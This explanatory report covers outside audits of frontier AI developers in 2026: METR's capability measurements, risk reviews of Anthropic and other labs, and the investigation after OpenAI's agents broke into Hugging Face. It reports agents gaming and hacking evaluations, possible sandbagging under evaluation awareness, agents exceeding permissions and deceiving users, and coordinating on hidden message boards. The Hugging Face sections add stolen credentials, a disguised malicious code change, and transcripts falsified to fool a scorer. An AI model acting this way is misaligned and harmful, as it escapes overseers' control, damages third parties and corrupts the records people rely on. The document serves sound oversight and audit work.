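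When there is little data, choices in the analysis matter more. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent systems by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It had also not yet published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, partly because it lacks the capacity to measure every model. A trigger that depended on METR's figures would not have worked for these three models.

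METR has since expanded its tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. In one, they had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

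More tasks won't help if models recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. The cheating METR found would raise a score, but a model could also underperform on purpose and stay below a threshold. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that ruling this out requires deep access to the company's internal systems, so an ordinary test before release cannot do it.

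### Five kinds of evidence when a test is not enough

Auditors can test checkpoints during training, so that the model has less time to change between tests. With a four-month doubling time, a capability grows by only about 9% in two weeks. OpenAI's terms of November 2026 allow outside assessors to see checkpoints, and the EU's code of practice for developers provides for evaluations during training. The main weakness is that an unfinished model may perform worse than the final one, which will have had more training and may have better tools. Tests as long as METR's are also too slow, because the developer could have several newer checkpoints before the results arrived. Auditors would need a short test for most checkpoints and could save the long one for any that showed a sudden change.

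A second approach is to compare successive versions, which can reveal a change in the pace of improvement even without agreement on the absolute level. METR used this approach in November 2025 when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step up from GPT-5. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes and reported finding no risk-critical changes to the model's design, training incentives or access to tools. Seven months later, the strict estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long.

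In a more recent example, METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic used the company's own index of test results to estimate that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included unreleased models, so an auditor who compared only public versions would have missed part of the change. Infobae reports that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

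Harder tasks can restore some of the range that a saturated test has lost. For a report published in May 2026, METR used eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also used MirrorCode, a benchmark it developed with the research organisation Epoch AI, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. But long tasks are expensive to build and to time with human experts, and they don't prevent cheating. METR found that agents had cheated in some long runs that appeared successful, in some cases by hacking the evaluation.

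A graded score may stay useful longer than a pass-or-fail one. METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which AI agents and people would make the same improvement to the same piece of work. METR first tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models it tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300, which left plenty of room to measure improvement. However, these results come from only one project, and METR based the human cost on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. For two of the older models, the apparent gains were random noise.

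Auditors can also look at how well agents do real work inside the company. This work gives models fewer signs that they are being tested, and it includes the vague instructions and broken tools that benchmarks usually leave out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

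These figures suggest a horizon of a few hours at most, well below even the strict estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam argues from similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. At a success rate of 80%, he calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and says benchmark-based estimates are more than 30 times as high. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, but Naam writes that this had been expected to account for a factor of up to 10, so much of the gap remains unexplained.

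Internal data can also mislead auditors. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If staff assign harder tasks within each time range, the success rate will understate the improvement. Employees' opinions are even less reliable than success rates. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Internal use also reveals little about abilities that employees don't normally use, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

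The last option is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise. Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on subjective judgements. It therefore published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, and had committed to do the same for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

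This approach could have settled a later disagreement about whether a higher threshold had been crossed. One way to reach that threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, probably in part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment Cotra wrote after METR published its November estimate, saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes a doubling but doesn't establish one. If the developer had to prove that it was below the threshold, that uncertainty would be enough to require stronger safeguards or an audit.

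The disadvantage is that a developer may pay for safeguards it doesn't yet need, and someone independent still has to judge whether its evidence is good enough. Once everyone treats a threshold as crossed, a higher score on the same test can't trigger anything more. Auditors would then need a higher threshold or a different kind of trigger, such as an incident or an agent's new permissions.

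## METR's scheduled risk reviews of AI developers in 2026

A scheduled review can begin without a test score triggering it. METR tried this approach with four developers in early 2026, assessing how they used AI internally. Later that year, it published reviews of sections of the risk reports that Anthropic's policy requires every three to six months. Those reviews started from Anthropic's argument that its models were safe enough, so METR could look for the assumptions the argument depended on.

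### Why METR assessed companies instead of releases

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with it on which non-public details could be published. It then wrote the industry-wide report, which came out on 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

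This was an entity-based assessment, meaning it examined whole companies and their internal use of AI rather than one model. METR had outlined this approach in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), planning to periodically assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

The schedule suits this risk because an agent inside a company could act against its instructions at any time, whether or not a release is near. If engineers start using a new model in January and the company releases a weaker version in May, a pre-release assessment would come four months after the stronger model began work and might examine only the weaker one. Assessors would also be under pressure to finish before the launch date. METR considers periodic assessment of companies much more promising for this kind of risk than the usual assessment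 of a single model at release.

Scheduled reviews have their own delays. METR published its review nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and it expected the risk to grow substantially within months. It investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face separately because it couldn't leave serious incidents for the next round.

METR focused on one threat, which it calls a rogue deployment, where a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It left out misuse by the public, for which a release date matters much more. The narrow scope probably made the work feasible, because METR could ask four companies the same specific question and give an answer with an upper limit. Assessing every danger from internal AI would have required experts in several other fields, and METR had fewer than 50 staff.

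### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence by three conditions, all of which would have to hold for agents to start a rogue deployment: the ability to do it, some tendency to try, and safeguards weak enough for the attempt to succeed.

| | Main evidence | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Companies' accounts of how they used agents, six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges | Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents |
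| Motive | Incidents from companies and from METR's own tests, and the incentives that training created | Agents often deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of none that took egregious steps towards long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity | Companies' descriptions of their monitoring and model design, and tests of models without written reasoning | Monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied |

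The incidents came from published company reports, private reports to METR, and cheating in METR's own tasks. METR charted each incident on two scales. The first was overreach, or how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's limits, for example by using computers it was not supposed to use. The second was deceptiveness, which included lying to users and erasing evidence. An agent that stayed within its permissions but lied about a failed result would score high on deceptiveness but not on overreach.

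These incidents show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often, because they are only the cases that someone noticed and reported. METR also considered companies' experiments on their own models, but gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to benchmarks meant to measure how inclined a model is to misbehave.

The evidence on opportunity depended heavily on how the models worked. METR found that the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, which made it likely that monitoring this reasoning would work. Information about the models' design supported this by showing that they couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Both the design limit and the absence of this training would make good validity conditions, because a developer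 that changed either would remove one of the reasons to trust its monitoring.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

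A rogue deployment needs all three elements, so showing that any one is missing is enough to rule it out. METR based its reassurance about the larger deployments on the lack of means, which is the element most likely to change with each training run. If METR had based its conclusion on strong safeguards, a company could have kept that conclusion valid for longer by maintaining them.

### What the companies could withhold

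The four companies took part voluntarily, and METR made concessions to get them to join. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another developer joined and then withdrew.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting details were removed without a note. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft and made minor edits in response.

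METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Customers and regulators therefore can't use the report to tell which of the four had the weakest monitoring, and that company faces little public pressure to improve.

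The agreements gave no company the right to approve the industry-wide report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. METR stands by its conclusions and calls the pilot an excellent step towards a method that others could repeat, but does not claim that it provided robust accountability. It wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. One reader objected in a comment below the report's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

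The concessions weaken some findings more than others. A company would be more likely to withhold evidence that made it look bad, so missing evidence would tend to make the report too reassuring. This does little to weaken METR's finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but an undisclosed weakness at one company could contradict its finding that agents could not make large ones robust.

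METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but it is unclear whether it has begun. METR's *Updates* list doesn't mention one through 5 November, although it also omits the first Frontier Risk Report. METR has since taken on other work that draws on the same small staff, including placing six people inside Anthropic.

### Who reviews Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's regular risk reports give an outside reviewer a written argument to test. Anthropic's policy also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, ask for an external review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the trust had not used this power for the August report and suggests that it should at least do so next time. METR's reviews came about through arrangements with the company.

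The August report is 186 pages long and describes Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), it covers three threats: misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. thezvi finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among them. METR reviewed the automated research sections of the February and August reports, and the misalignment section of the August report.

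### The assumptions behind the February report

In February, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. The concern is that a model able to do research by itself could speed up the development of weapons or more powerful AI. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) broke the argument into its main claims and assessed, for each one, whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed.

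The argument can be set out as four steps.

| Step in Anthropic's argument | Support | METR's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Mainly a survey of 16 employees | The survey could not establish a low probability |
| It therefore could not fully automate AI research | Follows from the step before | METR agreed, but partly because of outside evidence |
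| AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields | No explicit argument | Probably true, but needs evidence from those fields |
| Without full automation, the risk is low | Stated as sufficient | AI could speed up research dramatically while people still directed it |

Anthropic relied on the survey because its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen it. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen "Unlikely" and judged perfectly, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

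Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, so the corrections could only make the model look less capable. Anthropic would also have had to question some employees who gave the lowest answer to detect errors in both directions.

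The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees were told at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted, based on its own experiments on developers' productivity, that people can judge how AI affects their work. It recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording, and either adding an answer option for a chance below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic track measures that might give earlier warning, such as research spending and the efficiency of its training methods.

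Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original assessed the risk report as it stood, and the updated one allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In the original, METR objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five employees among those who thought the model was below the threshold, although that person had never directly answered the main question in the follow-up. METR also objected that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's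 tools. The updated review dropped these two objections and kept the rest. The corrections made Anthropic's account of the survey more accurate but did not make the survey better evidence. In its summary of both versions, METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original.

### Checking the weakest assumption first

An auditor can apply the same method to any safety argument by listing the assumptions it needs and working on the one that is least certain. Suppose an argument that a model is safe needs three things to be true. The tests must have measured the model's abilities correctly, the tests must have covered the dangerous abilities, and the company must be able to notice a sudden improvement. The auditor is 95% confident in the first assumption, 90% in the second and 60% in the third. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is

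0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.513

or about 51%. If the auditor confirmed that the tests had measured abilities correctly, this would rise only to 54%. Confirming that the company would notice a sudden improvement would raise it to about 86%. A check there is also eight times as likely to find a false assumption, because the chance of one is 40% instead of 5%.

A conclusion can still be true when the argument for it fails. Suppose the auditor also has outside evidence with an 80% chance of being enough to show that the model is safe. If this evidence and the company's argument are independent, the chance that both are inadequate is 0.487 × 0.20, or about 10%. The auditor could then be about 90% confident in the conclusion while rating the company's argument poor. METR reached a similar position on Opus 4.6. In practice, the two kinds of evidence may fail together, for instance if a model hides the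 same ability from employees and outside testers.

A reviewer can't always test the weakest assumption. METR did not investigate deeply whether AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. It could point out that Anthropic needed an argument for this assumption, but someone else would have to check that argument.

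The method can also miss weak assumptions in sections that nobody reviews. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic had by August discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests or answers, and had retroactively worsened its rating for one category of these weapons. A brief check of every section each year, like the NRC's guaranteed minimum for reactors, might have found the gap sooner, but only if the reviewer had tested the filters as well as read the report.

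### The reviews of October and November

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised the rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The rating for risk from automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic said it was less confident in it because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had set out this part of its argument more formally than the others, which should make its assumptions easier to find. But reviewers who see only the report can't check whether the stated facts are true, only whether the conclusions follow from them. Anthropic made no redactions when it reviewed METR's text, and METR changed none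 of its conclusions during that process.

METR had much more evidence for its November review of the section on automated research. It spent 11 weeks studying private test scores, information about how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with researchers. The work addressed the assumption, which METR had questioned in the spring, that risk stays low as long as AI can't fully automate research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the wider investigation.

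METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's August report put the speedup at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but the estimate was far too uncertain for the 0.03 gap to mean much.

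The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR's best guess was that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Most of the reasoning behind that figure is secret.

METR's case also has weak assumptions. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for that jump, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. thezvi replies that a single jump could explain the scores of the public models but not those of the newer unreleased ones. METR had other evidence for its conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

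Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially harmful and give other developers a roadmap. This is a reasonable objection to full publication, but it doesn't rule out a second group of reviewers with the same access.

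METR's terms changed over the year, and its deepest look at one company produced the most redactions.

| Work | What METR could use | What the company could block | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company assessment, May | Internal models and non-public information | Its own non-public information | Some, not all of them noted |
| February report, automated research, May | The report and a private supplement | The whole review | None |
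| August report, misalignment, October | The internal report only | The whole review | None |
| August report, automated research, November | The private report, internal data and interviews | Non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative in the linked investigation |

In November METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they have to rely on METR's judgement, which they could not fully see in the four-company report.

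The November review was probably too late to serve as an early warning. It appeared 113 days after the date Anthropic's report described, and in that time the company finished training at least two more models. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications.

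## The investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

An incident is a natural trigger for an audit because it proves that at least one safeguard has failed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they started about two months after OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs, and OpenAI decided which dates they could examine.

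### Ten weeks of warning signs

The break-in grew out of a problem that began in May, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Agents in training had tasks that needed files they couldn't reach, and some began leaving each other notes in an internal software store they all shared. The notes became an unofficial message board.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
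|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach blocked files and began leaving notes | No response recorded |
| Around 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software store during a hacking test | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that they didn't need to stop it |
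| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the administrator-level break-in, made repairs and let hacking tests resume |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert, and staff investigated |

OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on warning signs. OpenAI uses milder wording but concedes that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

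The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

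By then, nine days had passed since the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and the next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate this one. OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and that their work would inform OpenAI's report. OpenAI's report and the outside investigators' report both came out on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the other was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

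### Who set the questions and the dates

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their work in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.

They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed to the behaviour. The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

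OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune gives it as 7 to 13 July, the dates that nearly all the transcripts cover. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigators could not check whether agents had gained administrator access earlier.

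These dates excluded the May message boards and the 19 July break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or OpenAI's internal investigation and planned repairs. They could therefore study how the agents behaved during one week of July, but not why OpenAI had let the tests continue in June.

### Why two days were not enough

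The original plan was a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the visit. They got the full contents of the message board only late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

On a second visit on 5 and 6 August, they checked how complete their evidence was. They took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, but found only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

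The investigators stated this limitation in their second draft, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days with 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI chose the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. When the investigators repeated their check, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent in the set. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

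The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so they would have missed this if the investigation had ended on schedule. Other auditors could use the same check, since it needs only two records of the same events, such as messages and the logs of the agents that sent them. The check would also help them detect a developer that had withheld embarrassing transcripts.

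The investigators had much weaker access to the models. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also prevented the investigators from testing how the model would behave in similar situations. A developer could instead keep a sealed copy for supervised experiments on an isolated computer.

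The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits, which alone is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of a whole audit lasting weeks or months. OpenAI also raised the investigators' text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. Without a similar allowance, an auditor with the same transcripts would have learned much less in six days.

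### AI agents as readers

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all. So the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts, label behaviour and write summaries. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

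Some of their errors were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified transcripts found 96 but missed several, including one from the agent that had started the main message board.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

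GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have been a safer reader, though it could share some of the same weaknesses. Auditors could also plant known violations in the transcripts and count how many the AI reader finds.

Some of the AI-assisted results are reliable because the investigators could compare them with known answers. For example, they had to reconstruct the time of each action, and they tested their method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds. The tracing of messages is similarly well supported. Results about motives and deception are much weaker, because nobody had correct answers to compare them with and the investigators read only a small part of the transcripts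 themselves.

### What the investigators found

Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work and at times sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board.

The hacking test did contribute. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the test requires, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets that let them work for days. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. Their written reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the answers would have passed.

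The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool a check that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Earlier accounts, including The Decoder's, had said the aim was to steal answers. The new account is plausible but relies partly on AI-generated labels that the investigators had no time to check carefully. In a sample of 100 agents, the main motive was labeled as understanding the scorer for about 60% and as finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30%.

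Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. A developer therefore can't expect other agents to report it when one breaks the rules, at least with these models and instructions.

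About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. But the agents were trying to mislead a scorer that reads transcripts, and an auditor relies on the same records. METR argued in an October post that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, according to METR's list of posts. An auditor could also ask for a second record that agents can't reach, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

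### Questions about training and repairs

The investigation covered much less than METR proposed in July. The Decoder describes two groups of questions. The first is about the extent and nature of the bad behaviour, including whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances. The second is about how the behaviour arose in training and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause.

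| What METR's proposal calls for | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| The models, their reasoning, concealment and cooperation | Covered |
| Whether the agents would do worse in other conditions | Not covered |
| How training produced the behaviour | Not covered |
| Whether the repairs address the cause | Not covered |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | A little over 90% of activity on the main board |
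| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Not covered |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. This investigation did well as a first stage, but it left out the questions whose answers determine whether the same thing will happen again.

OpenAI's report suggests training as one possible cause. OpenAI was training the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents while the unofficial message board and internet access were available. If agents that used the board got higher rewards, the model may have learned to look for such channels. OpenAI's plan includes strengthening the barriers between agents and the internet, monitoring agents' reasoning more, and changing how it trains them. The barriers might work without removing the tendency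 to look for such channels, and the next set of agents might then look for another way around them.

An outside team could test this explanation by searching the training records from May to July for agents that used the board and comparing their rewards with those of other agents on the same tasks. If the difference was large, OpenAI could train a smaller model with and without those examples and see whether the tendency changed. METR's proposal includes experiments like this, in which researchers remove part of the training data to measure its influence.

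The excluded dates include 19 July, when agents based on a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store. OpenAI says that this model belonged to the same family as Astra, its next release, but had different later training. The incident is still some evidence that the problem wasn't limited to one unusual research model. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

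Part of the missing work came later, in a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, and METR published the results in October. METR also announced an inquiry into incidents at Anthropic in September. Its list of posts showed no report from that inquiry by late November, though the list also omits the Hugging Face report.

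### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

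Critics argue that a report isn't independent if the company under investigation can delete passages from it, end the arrangement or refuse the next investigation. The investigators partly confirm this concern, writing that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their decisions during editing and redaction.

In reply, the investigators point out that they took no payment and that OpenAI supplied more data than it had first agreed to, and they stand by their conclusions. At the start of their report, they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers who trust the investigators can use this statement to judge the redactions.

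The published answers to the seven agreed questions are unflattering to OpenAI, and the most important findings came from data the company added later, so the evidence doesn't suggest a cover-up on those questions. The limits on the investigation's scope probably protected OpenAI more than the redactions did, because the statement about redactions covers only what the investigators could examine.

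The clearest gap in the investigation is that it didn't examine the OpenAI staff who were supposed to prevent the incident. On 27 June, on-call responders advised that the test could continue, although they knew that agents were using a message board and had found a way to move through the network. The outside investigators had no mandate to ask why the responders gave this advice. OpenAI's report mentions it in one sentence without explaining it, although the company says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* also criticizes OpenAI for publishing almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. By contrast, the most serious nuclear investigations examine the regulator's own role as well.

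### Why counting incidents can mislead auditors

An incident can trigger an outside audit only after someone has noticed it, recognised that it is serious and told someone outside the company. OpenAI staff noticed parts of the problem in May and June but didn't recognise how serious it was. They noticed the final break-in because the agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and they connected it to Hugging Face with the victim's help. If the agents had been harder to detect or Hugging Face less alert, the audit might have started much later or not at all. Legal reporting deadlines don't solve this problem if they start running only when the company knows about the incident.

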